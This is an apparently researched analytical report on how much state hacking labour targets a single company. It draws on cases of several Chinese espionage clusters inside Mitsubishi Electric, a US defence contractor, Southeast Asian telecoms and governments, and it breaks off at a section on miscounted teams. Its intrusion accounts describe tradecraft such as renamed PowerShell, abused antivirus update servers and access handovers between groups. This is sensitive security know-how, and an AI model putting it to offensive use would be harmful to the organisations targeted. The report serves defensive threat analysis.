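# How much state hacking effort a single company can draw

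## What counts as effort, and how outsiders can see it

Effort here means how many people a state assigns to hacking one company, and how long they work on it. State services, meaning the intelligence and military bodies that run hacking operations and the contractors who work for them, have broken into company networks since at least the early 2000s. They take weapon designs, chemical processes, call records and source code, and a few AI developers now hold models that a state might want just as much. Governments and security firms have published a great deal about the software flaws and malware used in these intrusions, but very little about the labour. A company planning its defences needs the labour figure too, because four people who spend an afternoon a week on an intrusion pose a different threat from forty who work on nothing else, even if both groups use the same malware.

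### Units and names

An operator is a person who carries out intrusions by hand, logging in with a stolen password, looking around the network, and choosing files to copy. An operator-year is one operator working full time for a year, or about 220 working days. Support effort is the work other people do to make the operator's work possible or useful, such as finding software flaws, writing malware, renting servers, translating and reading the stolen files, or recruiting an employee inside the target. It should be counted separately because most of it serves many targets at once.

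Operators work in teams, which here means groups of people who work together under one manager. Outsiders rarely see a team, so they take traces that seem to belong together, such as an internet address, a piece of malware, or a habit of typing commands in a certain order, and group them into activity clusters. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, usually wants at least two related events before it opens a cluster, but it does not need to know who is behind them. It normally watches for six months or more before it treats the activity as the work of a single actor, and it needs even stronger evidence before it names that actor.

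A named actor of this kind, such as APT10, is a group. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, different organisations' definitions of the same group may only partly overlap. A group may therefore correspond to one team, several teams, or part of a team.

Three more terms describe the course of an intrusion. Tasking is the instruction from a service or a paying customer that assigns a team to a target. Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before being discovered. Eviction is the planned removal of all known intruder access from a network. It can leave behind back doors that defenders have not found.

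### Who hacks for China

Most of the public evidence on large efforts concerns China, where hackers have several employers. *A three-beat waltz*, by the French security firm Sekoia, lists the main ones as the People's Liberation Army, the Ministry of State Security (the civilian intelligence service) and the Ministry of Public Security (the police). State security oversees most of the hacking abroad, according to *Here to Stay* (Hmaidi, 2023). Its provincial departments, like those of the police, run operations with considerable autonomy and contract work out to private companies. Municipal and provincial offices appear to hire hackers whenever they have an intelligence need of their own, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community*. SentinelOne's *China's Hacking Ecosystem* adds that the government's targeting requirements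 lead independent contractors to compete with one another. It also says that state research institutes and military manufacturers that want foreign technology may turn to the army's hacking units or ask state security for help. Several of these groups can therefore target the same foreign company at once if it has something worth stealing.

### The sum

If several teams can share a target, the effort on it is a sum:

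effort on a target = sum over teams of (operators × share of their time × years) + the target's share of support effort

In a hypothetical case, three teams of four operators each spend a quarter of their time on one company for two years. Each team contributes 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 operator-years, so the three contribute 6, not counting support. The twelve operators are equivalent to three working full-time. Multiplying operators by years without accounting for the share of their time would give 24 operator-years.

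The support term is harder to calculate because it requires a rule for dividing shared work among targets. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a workshop of ten people writes malware for use against fifty targets. An even split assigns each target a fifth of a person-year every year. But if two of the ten spend six months on a flaw in the one brand of remote-access device that a particular company uses, that whole person-year counts toward that company's total.

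In practice, support for hacking in China is shared widely. Cybernews' *Chinese spies target networks carrying your data* reports that Check Point, an Israeli security firm, has traced malware and infrastructure in three separate espionage clusters, active across 21 countries, to what may be a common supplier, which it calls CopperDragon. American officials described a similar arrangement in August 2026, according to ITPro's *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA*. They said a hacker-for-hire outfit known as QTFY served both state security and the army, and ran a network of hijacked household devices that it and other hackers could use to hide their location.

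State hackers get some of their exploits from a national supply. According to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report newly found software flaws to the government before they tell the software's maker, and the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws it receives this way. In testimony to the commission, Kozy (2022) credited the ministry's 13th Bureau, which has a foothold in China's flaw-hunting community, with providing better exploits and tools.

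Dividing the effort of building a tool evenly among its victims is a fair way to account for it, but it understates the danger to each victim. If a tool took ten person-years to build, an intruder can use all of its capabilities against each company, no matter how many others are attacked with it.

The operator-year's own weakness is that it measures human time rather than what that time achieves. The Hans India's *China's cyber espionage becomes harder to contain due to AI-enabled scale, speed*, which summarises another outlet's report, links the 2026 breach of the American software provider ConnectWise to a China-aligned group whose AI-enabled tool automated parts of the campaign. An operator with such a tool can probably achieve more in a year than one could in 2014, so operator-years from different periods are not directly comparable.

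### Four kinds of evidence

Incident response reports come from the specialists whom a victim hires to find out what happened and clean up. They are most useful for estimating the "years" term, for the one network the responders examined. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual summary from Google's incident response business Mandiant, gives a median dwell time of 14 days across the investigations of 2025, and 122 days for cyber espionage. Dwell times have reached nearly 400 days with BRICKSTORM, a back door that hackers plant on network equipment where ordinary security software does not run. The standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days, so the victim of such a long intrusion cannot see how or when the intruder got in, and can prove only part of its duration. BRICKSTORM also routinely survives a standard clean-up, so the date of an apparent eviction may be wrong too.

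Dwell time understates access, but it can also greatly overstate labour, because an implant that checks in once a day for a year takes up almost no one's time. Responders also learn little about how many people were involved or what share of their time they spent, since a log records what an account did, and either one person or a shift of four could have been using it. Kutscher reports that Mandiant's own people spent over 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025, about 280 person-years at eight hours a day, but outsiders have no comparable record of the attackers' hours.

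Responders' findings become public only if the victim allows it. Hewlett-Packard kept quiet about intrusions, and so did Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Japan's largest defence contractor, in 2011. *A one-sided Affair* (Soesanto 2020) recounts that Japanese officials first heard of the Mitsubishi breach from the press. The intruders had infected 83 computers in at least 11 locations with eight kinds of malware. These figures are unusually good for a public case, but they do not show whether one well-equipped team did it or several.

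Vendor telemetry is the stream of signals that a security firm collects from its customers' machines. It covers many networks, so it is the best guide to how many groups went after a target, which is to say how many terms the sum has. It also says something about the share of time, since a group with many victims cannot give much of its year to each. What it hides is the people. The count of groups can go wrong in both directions:

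- It comes out too high when one actor carries several names. Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025), in *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, collected 3,287 names for hacking actors and could reduce them to 977 sets of aliases. After hackers used the software maker SolarWinds to reach its customers in 2020, Mandiant tracked them as a new cluster, UNC2452, and only many months later merged it into APT29, a group it already knew. Anyone who counted in between had one actor too many.
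- It comes out too low when several actors share a tool. Analysts at first put all activity involving the Winnti malware down to a single "Winnti Group", and later found several actors behind it, as Roa and colleagues recount.

Better analysis only partly solves this problem. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, combined two large public databases with details from the underlying reports and found that 64% of groups had no unique technique, software or exploited flaw. A firm also cannot simply check its count against another's. Bouwman and colleagues had full access to the paid feeds of two leading vendors and found an overlap of only 2.5% to 4.0% on tracked actors, as cited in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges in *Updated Cyber Threat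 Actor Naming System* (2026) that like-for-like comparisons are rarely possible because no two organisations see the same part of the landscape.

What outsiders see also depends on what security firms choose to publish. *A tale of two cybers*, an academic study of 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 of them from commercial vendors, argues that the reports are mainly marketing and that firms favour prominent victims and novel methods. A large company therefore has a good chance of appearing in them, but a routine intrusion that relied on stolen passwords for years may never be reported. This bias also affects comparisons between states. Yoffe, Matania and Sommer write in *The rise of responsible behavior* that Western firms weigh national security when they write about Western hackers. A shortage of public reports on Western services is therefore weak evidence that their efforts are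 small.

Indictments and other court papers are where to look for named people, their employers and their assignments. They tend to undercount both people and victims, because prosecutors charge the people they can identify and list the victims they can document. In 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers over intrusions at six American victims. All five belonged to the unit that Mandiant had linked to the group APT1, and Mandiant had by then counted 141 companies that the group had compromised since 2006. The ratio of five officers to six victims mostly reflects what the prosecutors chose to bring, not how many people the unit assigned to each victim.

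Court papers give little detail about how the accused divided their time, and their dates can make an effort look longer than it was. In the QTFY case, an FBI agent wrote in an affidavit that the hacking ran from 2018 through 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How China-linked hackers targeted NASA, Senate and US critical networks*. That period covers the contractor's work against several federal bodies as well as hospitals, power companies and banks, so it does not mean eight years of work on any one target.

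Leaked internal files come closest to showing the whole product inside the brackets, since a firm's chats, contracts and staff lists can show who worked on what. They can also show support effort. The Wall Street Journal examined files from a contractor called ZRON in an article that Mint carries as *How a Chinese hacking firm tapped AI to supercharge cyber-spying*. ZRON's staff marketed a platform that sorts and summarises foreign governments' documents for Chinese security agencies, and one employee told a colleague that AI could write the risk assessments in its reports.

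But a contractor's leaked files show only part of the effort. The Journal could not tell how many of the documents ZRON had obtained itself, or whether it had delivered them to anyone. Minval Politika's *WSJ*, a Russian-language account of the article, notes that customers appear in the chats mostly under code names. A leak also leaves out other teams on the same target and the service's own officers, so it understates the total effort. It can overstate what the contractor achieved, because some of the material is sales talk. A contractor's customers may not care much about companies. Of 120 agreements in the leaked files of i-Soon, another contractor, 66 were with police bodies and 22 with state security.

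### A floor and a ceiling

No public source states operator-years per target. The managers who assign the work could probably calculate the figure, but they keep it secret. Everyone else lacks at least one of the formula's factors, most often the share of time, which leaves almost no trace on a victim's network. Any published figure for the effort on one company is therefore an inference and should be given as a range.

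The invented company from before shows how widely estimates of effort can vary. Suppose its analysts find three activity clusters over two years and guess, from similar cases, that a team has four operators. The same traces would fit 2 operator-years of effort if all three clusters are really one team that spent a quarter of its time on the company, or 24 if they are three teams that worked on nothing else.

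Other evidence can narrow this range. A long list of other victims lowers the estimated share of time spent on the company, and a leaked staff list can replace the guess about team size. The floor is still more reliable than the ceiling, because it can rest on documented activity, while the ceiling covers only the teams that somebody noticed. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton gave a similar caution about its own study of Chinese operations, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Report Shows How China Has Been Using Cyberattacks Over the Past Decade*. It said that open sources probably cannot show the full extent of China's capabilities, since China may have held some of them back or used them without anyone publicly attributing the attack. If a fourth team of the same size worked full time on the invented company and nobody caught it, the true figure could be as high as 32 without the analysts'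 data showing it.

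## Several Chinese groups inside one victim

Real victims have faced the same puzzle as the invented company. In six public cases, investigators or reporters counted several groups inside one victim, or inside a few similar ones, and linked most of the groups to China. Three of the cases involve companies: Mitsubishi Electric in Japan, an unnamed American defence contractor, and telecom operators in Southeast Asia. (According to press reports, several groups were also inside Hewlett-Packard.) The other three cases involve governments, and are included because their investigators had a better view of the groups at work.

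### Mitsubishi Electric

Mitsubishi Electric, which builds defence electronics, power equipment and railway systems, has the longest list of named intruders. Breached.company's *In-Depth Article on Cyberattacks Against Mitsubishi Electric Corp* lists four, a count that goes back to the Japanese daily Asahi Shimbun. Aurora Panda, which mostly targets ministries and IT companies, reportedly attacked around 2013. An unidentified group using Emdivi malware attacked around 2015, the year hackers used the same malware against Japan's pension service. In 2017 the company detected BlackTech, which had got in through an affiliate in China. Tick, which looks for defence information, also got in through a Chinese affiliate, and the press blames it for a breach that came to light in 2019.

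These dates are about two years apart, but they mark only when each attack happened or was discovered. No public source gives the date when any of the four groups lost access, so they could have overlapped for years or not at all.

The company has confirmed much less. Mitsubishi Electric's *不正アクセスによる個人情報と企業機密の流出可能性について（第 3 報）* (2020), its third statement on a possible leak of personal data and company secrets, covers only the 2019 breach and names no group, but it describes the intrusion in some detail. On 18 March 2019 the intruders used a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix, against a server in China that managed the local antivirus software. They then spread by using the server's ability to send updates to every machine it protected. On 3 April they used a computer in China to attack the equivalent server in Japan in the same way.

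Antivirus software detected odd behaviour on 28 June, 102 days after the first attack. The intruders had been running their malware through PowerShell, a standard Windows tool, which they had renamed to look like a web browser. The company searched about 245,000 computers and servers for renamed copies, and by 17 July it had blocked every outside address the intruders were using. It suspected that 132 machines were infected. Nine of them, all in Japan, involved personal data or information important enough to report to customers.

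The company said that the intruders might have taken technical documents, investment plans, progress reports and order figures. In February 2020 it said that they might also have taken a document that the defence ministry had marked as sensitive. The ministry had lent the document on paper, and the company admitted that it should have kept it on paper, in a dedicated room. The company maintained that its most confidential technology was safe.

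Press accounts went further, and they do not quite agree with the company or with each other:

- On the way in, Dark Reading's *China-Based Cyber Espionage Group Reportedly Behind Breach at Mitsubishi Electric* describes a hijacked user account at a Chinese affiliate, while the company's account starts with the zero-day. Both could be true of different stages.
- On scale, Jeong, in *Mitsubishi Suffers Cyber Attack... Concerns Over Defense Information Leak*, relays an Asahi report of an internal investigation covering 120 PCs and 40 servers, not 132 machines.
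- On the loot, Cybersecurity Help's *Technical details of Japan’s next-gen missile possibly stolen via cyber attack* says that the defence ministry suspected the theft of performance requirements for a hypersonic missile. The incident tracker of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists the theft as a fact.

The press also disagrees about who did it. Asahi and Nikkei, another Japanese daily, named Tick, citing unnamed company officials. Weeks later Mitsubishi Electric was still saying that forged source addresses made the attacker hard to identify. Breached.company blames BlackTech for the loss of personal data on more than 8,000 employees, applicants and retirees, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations attributes stolen employee data to Tick. If these are the same records, either one attribution is wrong or both groups were in the network in 2019, and their intrusions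 overlapped instead of one following the other.

The claim that Tick works for the Chinese army is fairly well supported, and much better supported than the claim that Tick was the group inside Mitsubishi Electric. According to *内外情勢の回顧と展望*, the Japanese Ministry of Justice's annual review of security threats, the army's Unit 61419 backs Tick, and Tick was very likely involved in attacks on Japan's space agency and about 200 other organisations. In that case, police referred a Chinese Communist Party member to prosecutors for renting servers under false names. Soesanto, writing a year before the review, left Tick unassigned but placed the Emdivi user under the Ministry of State Security.

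The list may also be incomplete. Security Affairs reported another attack in November 2020, after which the company checked 8,653 accounts of its business partners for leaked bank details. The attacker could have been a fifth group or one of the four returning.

### The American defence contractor

The evidence for several groups at the defence contractor comes from the responders, who published very little about how they reached that conclusion. CISA, the American civilian cyber defence agency, and a private firm worked in the contractor's network from November 2021 to January 2022. *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (2022), a joint advisory by CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, reports their finding that "likely multiple APT groups" had compromised the network. APT (advanced persistent threat) is the industry's term for skilled and usually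 state-backed hackers. NSA (2022), a press release, also uses the word "likely", and neither document gives the number of groups.

The advisory dates the first known access, to the contractor's email server, to mid-January 2021. The intruders were searching mailboxes within four hours. They returned in February, spent three days typing commands, and collected contract documents from shared drives by hand. In early March someone exploited four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, email server software, to plant 17 copies of China Chopper, a small script that gives remote control of a web server. Later that month someone put a back door called HyperBro on three systems. From late July to mid-October a custom program, CovalentStealer, copied out the remaining sensitive files. The intruders kept their access until mid-January 2022, about two months after CISA had started work.

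CISA does not say which group did which of these things, so the stolen data cannot be attributed to particular groups. The March break-in to the Exchange server may have been the work of a second group, since whoever had been reading mail there since January had no obvious need to break in again, and many hackers were exploiting the same four flaws in March. But a single careful group might also have wanted extra ways in.

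Two of CovalentStealer's configurations contained file paths and login details specific to this contractor, so someone had studied where the company kept its documents and set up the tool to fetch them. That work counts in full towards the contractor's total, whoever wrote the tool.

Outsiders inferred the link to China. CPO Magazine's *CISA Alert* notes that the agencies named no group, then suggests two Chinese ones, APT27 because it had used HyperBro elsewhere and Hafnium because it led the exploitation of the Exchange flaws. It considers Iranian and North Korean groups less likely. The use of HyperBro is a reasonable clue, but the Exchange flaws are a poor one because so many others were exploiting them.

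### Telecom operators in Southeast Asia

The telecom operators are the best-documented company case. The security firm Cybereason investigated intrusions at several of them in early 2021, and its report *DeadRinger* sorts the findings into three activity clusters.

Cluster A had been in the network since at least 2018. It worked in four phases, starting each by exploiting an Exchange server and planting China Chopper, and it changed tools between phases as defenders reacted. Cybereason dated its arrival by the creation time of a back door called PcShare. An internet address written into that back door also appeared in a scheduled task on the network, which supported the date. If that date is right, the intruders had been inside for at least two and a half years before Cybereason's software was installed.

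Cluster B did not appear until the last quarter of 2020. It had its own control servers (the outside machines from which intruders direct their malware) and its own main tool, a rare back door called Nebulae. When Cybereason blocked Nebulae, the operators immediately relaunched it through a different legitimate program. This is one of the few public signs of the labour involved, since someone evidently noticed the block and responded.

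Cluster C consisted of little more than one back door on the web login page for company email. There were only a few copies from 2017 to 2020, but in March 2021 the intruders installed it on more than 20 machines in a short time. Cybereason suggests that the intruders may have lost access and needed it back, or may have joined the rush to attack unpatched Exchange servers that month.

The three clusters collected different things, at least judging by the traces that survive. Cluster A copied the central database of user accounts and packed other data into password-protected archives. Cluster B put a program that records keystrokes on a few high-value machines, probably to catch administrators' passwords. Cluster C captured the username and password of anyone who logged in to webmail. Cybereason thinks all three were interested in call records, which show who phoned whom and when. It suspects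 that cluster A was the work of a group it had caught stealing such records in 2019.

Cybereason matched cluster A to Soft Cell by the attackers' habits. Tools had the same names in this investigation and the earlier one into Soft Cell, including a script called "a.bat", and the operators typed nearly identical commands. One program still contained the name of a folder on its developer's computer, and that name matched the ones in earlier Soft Cell tools. The main evidence for cluster B was Nebulae, which another firm had already tied to Naikon, a group that researchers attribute to an army unit in Chengdu. A fake system file also misspelt "Corporation" and "Windows" in its description, the same two mistakes found in a 2016 file that opened a decoy document about the South China Sea dispute. SC Media reports that Cybereason had high confidence in the match for cluster A and moderate confidence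 for cluster B. The only link between cluster C and a known group is a resemblance to code once used by APT27.

The attribution of cluster A to Soft Cell is somewhat uncertain. BlackBerry, which also sells security software, had found an identical PcShare file in 2019 and suspected a different group, Tropic Trooper. Cybereason concluded that the same actor carried out both intrusions, but could not say whether Soft Cell and Tropic Trooper were the same group.

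At some operators all three clusters were present at around the same time, in a few instances on the same computers. This is the clearest public evidence of clusters being inside the same company at once. Cybereason says it cannot tell whether the clusters are three independent actors or three teams working for one, although its press release, Cybereason (2021), suggests that a central body gave all three their tasks. Cluster C might also belong with cluster A, because its back door can work with China Chopper. A cautious count for the operators with all three clusters is two or three sets of people.

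### Three clusters in a government network

The victims in the next three cases were not companies. Governments hold diplomatic and military secrets that few firms have, so these cases cannot show how often several groups target the same company. They do show how investigators tell groups apart. The most useful is Crimson Palace, the security firm Sophos's name for an operation inside a government organisation in Southeast Asia.

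*Surfacing a Hydra* (Demboski, 2024), a Black Hat security conference presentation on the Sophos investigation, distinguishes three clusters, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie. All three were active in March 2023. Bravo appears only in that month, Alpha continued until August, and Charlie was still there in May 2024, 14 months after its first trace.

Investigators sort the activity by linking small traces that mean little alone. For example, thousands of intruders use the same command to copy passwords out of a computer's memory. But investigators can link one use of it to other traces through the user account it ran under, the machine it ran on, the time it ran, and the outside server contacted by any back door on that machine. They start a new cluster when they find traces they can't link to an existing one.

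The first clues are the user accounts and machines. If one set of activity keeps to certain stolen accounts and servers while another uses different ones, they may well be the work of different people. The subnet (block of network addresses) from which a login comes also helps, since an operator tends to come back through a foothold that already works. These clues could not settle the matter alone in Crimson Palace, where Demboski lists the same endpoints, servers and set of administrator credentials among the overlaps between clusters. A shared password is ambiguous because two teams can each steal it from the same machine without knowing of one another.

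Timing also helps distinguish teams. Bursts of activity that start and stop together suggest one team, and Bravo's brief appearance set it apart from the long-lived Charlie. The time of day is better evidence of where the operators are than of which team they belong to. The clusters shared Chinese working hours, which supports a Chinese origin but doesn't help tell one team from another.

The tools separated the clusters better. Alpha used a family of five, including the back doors EAGERBEE and PhantomNet, while Bravo used CCoreDoor, which other researchers call EtherealGh0st. Common techniques helped less, because both Alpha and Bravo copied passwords from Windows memory, as most intruders do. Some clusters also shared more unusual habits, including overwriting ntdll.dll, a core Windows component that security software relies on to watch programs, and creating a file named "443.txt". An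 analyst who gave these habits enough weight might treat two of the clusters as one.

The last test is which control servers each set of malware contacted. This is strong evidence, because someone has to rent and run each server, and whoever controls it receives what the malware sends. But it doesn't prove whether the teams were separate, since one supplier can run servers for several teams, and a single team can use different servers for different jobs so that losing one does not expose the rest.

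Together, these clues make a good case that three clusters of activity went on in the same network, each with its own tools and servers, though no single clue would be enough. Matching the clusters to known groups is harder. Alpha alone overlaps with BackdoorDiplomacy, REF5961, Worok and TA428, four actors that other firms had already named, so counting names instead of clusters would turn this one cluster into four groups. Sophos reported that the intruders stole military documents about the South China Sea, among other files.

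Unit 42 described a similar case in September 2023, again in a Southeast Asian government. It distinguished three clusters by their tools, servers and ways of working, and linked them with moderate or somewhat higher confidence to the groups Stately Taurus, Alloy Taurus and Gelsemium. Some of the activity took place at the same time on the same machines. Alloy Taurus is Unit 42's name for Soft Cell, the group that Cybereason had found alongside two other clusters at the telecom operators. Two firms have therefore each found this group with others, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one firm's habit of splitting activity too finely.

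Unit 42 later reported three clusters in one government during 2025. The firms counted three groups in each of these cases, but three is probably not a natural limit, since each firm could count only the groups it could see.

### How common it is

Firms and agencies choose which cases to publish, so those cases can't show how often this happens. Mandiant has the best public figures on frequency because it reports on all its investigations, not only the interesting ones.

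Mandiant found multiple groups in 29% of the responses covered by the 2021 edition of its annual M-Trends summary, its employee Stone said in Channel Futures' *FireEye Mandiant*. In the 2022 edition the share was a quarter, and Mandiant adds that the groups may have been working separately or together. Finding several intruders in one network was therefore fairly common, and a company that finds one should look for others.

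The figures are much weaker evidence about states, because they include criminals. Ransomware gangs often buy access from specialists in breaking into networks, and the buyer and seller can count as two groups. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2022* (2022) says that ransomware was so widespread that it helped pull down the typical dwell time across all cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 investigations include 15 espionage cases and 25 cases with more than one group. All 15 espionage cases could be among the 25, or none of them.

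The share also depends on how finely Mandiant divides its clusters. It began tracking more than 1,100 new threat actors in the year before the 2022 edition. If some of them prove to be old groups, as the SolarWinds hackers did, a few cases with two intruders may have had only one. But responders often stop once they have removed the known intruder and restored the systems, so they might miss a quiet second group. It is hard to say which error is larger. A quarter is a fair guess for the share of cases with more than one intruder of any kind, but there is no comparable figure for two or more Chinese groups in the same company.

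| Victim | Groups or clusters | Overlap in time | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi Electric, about 2013 to 2019 | 4 reported | Apparently in succession; overlap possible | Weak: press reports and unnamed officials; the company named no group |
| US defence contractor, 2021 to 2022 | "Likely multiple", no number given | Unclear; intruders had access for a year | Weak: the agencies named no group, and the link to China is a trade magazine's inference |
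| Telecom operators in Southeast Asia, 2017 to 2021 | 3 clusters | Yes at some operators, sometimes on the same machines | High for one cluster, moderate for the second, similar code only for the third |
| Southeast Asian government (Crimson Palace), 2023 to 2024 | 3 clusters | Yes, all three in March 2023 | Good for separate clusters and a Chinese origin; partial for named groups |
| Southeast Asian government, reported in 2023 | 3 clusters | Yes, at times on the same machines | Moderate or somewhat higher for each named group |
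| One government, 2025 | 3 clusters | All within the same year | One firm's analysis |

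## Whether several groups mean one decision or many

Analysts may find three clusters of hacking activity in a network for several reasons, so the count alone does not show that a state assigned three teams to it. One authority may have divided the work, or one group may have broken in and then let another use its access. Rival offices may have wanted the same secrets without knowing about each other. Several groups may have exploited the same flaw in widely used software in the same week, or the analysts may have miscounted. Each possibility would leave different traces and change the estimate of effort in a different way.

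### One authority divides the work

A ministry or military command can split a job among several teams and keep them from interfering with each other. Teams managed this way should rarely work on the same machine at once, should use what the others have already stolen, and should repeat little of each other's work.

The best public example is Crimson Palace, the operation against a Southeast Asian government. Sophos' *Operation Crimson Palace* argues, mainly from timing, that the operation's three clusters, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, were coordinated. They were rarely very active on the same day, and Alpha went quiet for three days in June 2023 during Charlie's busiest period. They targeted several of the same main servers, but seldom the same one on the same day. Alpha was busiest on Fridays, Bravo in the middle of the week, and Charlie from Monday to Wednesday. Alpha and Bravo also used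 the same administrator account on different machines.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The account was so insecure that testers had also broken into it during an internal security test, so two teams could easily have found it separately. Bravo was active for only three weeks, so the evidence for its midweek habit comes from about nine days. Charlie's Monday peak comes partly from one burst in June, which fell on a public holiday in the victim's country. Charlie probably chose that day because few defenders would be at work, regardless of what Alpha was doing.

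Teams that are seldom busy will seldom overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two unconnected teams are each busy on 10% of the 130 weekdays in six months. They would overlap on about one day. If each were busy on 40% of those weekdays, they would overlap on about 21, and chance would be unlikely to explain a near-total lack of overlap.

A pattern of alternating days, even if real, could come from separate teams or from one team with two jobs, so the timing is better evidence against coincidence than for separate teams. The technical part of Sophos' *Operation Crimson Palace* reports that Alpha and Charlie used almost the same PowerShell command to pull chosen users' login records. They may have learned it from the same manual or been the same people. If they were separate teams, they were repeating each other's work.

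Sophos acknowledges that its software ran on only some of the victim's machines and missed the original break-in, so Alpha could have been active elsewhere during its pauses. The firm has high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the activity, but only moderate confidence that a single organisation directed it. It thinks separate actors working in tandem are more likely, but does not rule out that one group with many tools and several operators did everything. Sophos is less careful in its press release, which describes distinct groups under a central state authority.

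If that is right, all three teams belong in the sum, and whoever assigned them could assign more. But they should not count equally. Four operators working full time for Bravo's three weeks would add 60 working days, or about 0.27 operator-years, while Charlie stayed for more than a year.

### One group lets another in

A group that already has access can also install another group's malware and hand over the connection. The second group's back door should then appear inside the first group's session, without a separate break-in.

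Trend Micro's *The Rise of Collaborative Tactics Among China-aligned Cyber Espionage Campaigns* (2025) describes two cases in which the security firm believes a group it calls Earth Estries shared its access with another, Earth Naga. The targets were a retail company in November 2024 and a Southeast Asian government agency in March 2025. The paper calls this kind of sharing "Premier Pass".

At the government agency, Earth Estries broke into an internal web server on 22 January 2025 and installed CrowDoor, its own back door. By March its tools were on several other machines. From 18 March it tried three ways of installing a second back door, ShadowPad, and one copy arrived through a CrowDoor session. That copy contacted a control server that Trend Micro links to Earth Naga.

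Trend Micro infers collaboration only if three conditions hold:

- There is no sign that one group hijacked the other's access.
- The second malware arrives in the same process or network session as the first.
- Analysts cannot attribute the second malware, or its control server, to the first group.

The third condition has the weakest support. Many Chinese groups use ShadowPad, so the case for Earth Naga's involvement rests largely on who was using one server. Trend Micro thinks the two groups' earlier overlap in tools came from a shared supplier. If that supplier also provided servers, Earth Estries could have left all these traces without anyone from Earth Naga accessing the network. The retail case and a similar attempt that Trend Micro blocked in late 2023 make a handover more plausible, but a regular customer of the supplier would also leave the same traces repeatedly. Signs that different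 people were at work after the suspected handover, such as new working hours or an interest in different files, would be better evidence.

Trend Micro presented the model as tentative and based on few incidents. Its *Annual APT Report 2025* says the two groups "significantly transformed initial access", which is a strong conclusion to draw from two cases.

A handover adds a second team without a second break-in. At the government agency, Earth Naga would have skipped the 55 days of work between the first compromise and the first ShadowPad, so counting two complete intrusions would overstate the effort. Investigators can also undercount the effort. Trend Micro describes another arrangement, in which one group prepares a connection through an ordinary cloud service for another to use, and investigators might then never notice the second team. Passwords are even easier to pass on, as a Sophos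 executive points out in Dark Reading's *Chinese Threat Clusters Triple-Team High-Profile Asia Government Org*, and the recipients may have a completely different mission.

### Rivals with the same target

China's provincial offices and competing contractors make accidental overlap likely. If two customers want the same company's files, each may send its own team without anyone deciding the total effort. Such teams would probably steal the same files, keep separate servers, and continue regardless of what the other does.

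In the clearest public case, two Russian groups broke into the US Democratic National Committee's network separately. CrowdStrike, the security firm the committee called in, found both there in May 2016 (CrowdStrike, 2020). Cozy Bear, also called APT29, had been in the network since summer 2015. Fancy Bear, which CrowdStrike associates with Russian military intelligence, broke in in April 2016. They used different malware, but they compromised the same systems and each stole the same credentials. CrowdStrike found no collaboration and no sign that either group knew about the other.

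Anyone managing both groups would have had little reason to steal the same passwords twice. Sending in a second group also risked exposing the first. The committee's IT contractor noticed very conspicuous activity on 28 April, in the month Fancy Bear arrived, and CrowdStrike started work three days later. If Fancy Bear caused that activity, it made Cozy Bear lose access it had held since the previous summer. CrowdStrike says that because of this risk, Western agencies almost never enter the same target without consulting each other first, whereas Russia's services are rivals and often enter without consulting.

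The case helps test the evidence for coordination in Crimson Palace. Both involved shared machines and shared credentials, so that sharing is not good evidence of coordination. Crimson Palace differs in its alternating schedule. CrowdStrike's finding is also limited, because two services in Moscow could have an understanding that left no trace in a victim's network, though the repeated theft makes such an understanding unlikely.

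The nearest Chinese example rests on much less evidence. Trend Micro lists two telecom operators, in April and July 2025, that Earth Estries and Earth Naga compromised separately. It thinks the two groups shared access elsewhere, but that partnership does not explain every victim they have in common.

All the hours that rival teams spend count towards the effort, including wasted hours. But the total reflects how many customers want the company's secrets, and it can grow without any senior official singling the company out.

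### A flaw that brings everyone at once

Several groups sometimes break into the same company for reasons that have little to do with it. When a flaw turns up in widely used software, many groups use it to break into whatever they can reach. They should arrive at about the same time and through the same flaw, and most victims should see little activity afterwards.

The antivirus firm ESET (2021) found that several groups sometimes targeted the same organisation when four Microsoft Exchange flaws were being exploited in March 2021. These flaws also figured in the defence contractor and telecom cases. ESET identified more than ten groups that had probably used them, and found web shells (scripts like China Chopper) on over 5,000 machines in more than 115 countries.

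ESET's list contains six known espionage groups, four sets of activity that ESET could not match to anyone, and one cryptocurrency-mining campaign, so it does not amount to ten Chinese state teams.

Calling the flaws public is also only partly accurate, because several groups were using them before Microsoft released its fix on 2 March. Tick, the group that the press blamed for the 2019 Mitsubishi Electric breach, was using them by 28 February. APT27 and Calypso followed on 1 March, and the Winnti Group began a few hours before the fix. These groups cannot have worked out the exploit by studying the fix, and Recorded Future, a threat intelligence firm, also concludes that several Chinese groups had it as a zero-day. It seems very unlikely that they all discovered it independently in the same few days, so somebody probably shared it, though ESET could not tell how.

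That would be coordination over tools, not necessarily over targets. The early victims included an IT services company in East Asia, governments in the Middle East and South America, and an oil company, which doesn't suggest that the groups shared an assignment.

The effort per victim can be tiny. One unidentified actor targeted about 650 servers between 3 and 5 March. Even ten people working eight hours a day on nothing else would have had only about 22 minutes for each server. ESET saw that actor install further malware on only a few selected machines, and it might have put more work into those.

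Some groups may not have needed the exploit. ESET could not rule out that they had taken over web shells planted by others, in which case two groups would be using the same web shell without any agreement between them. Groups also kept arriving after the first month. Cybersecurity Help's *China-linked espionage campaign targeting Asia and NATO member* describes a later cluster that was still using old Exchange flaws to enter unpatched servers. A gap between two groups' arrival dates therefore does not rule out coincidence.

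### Miscounted teams

The last explanation is that analysts have split one team into several clusters, or merged several teams into one.

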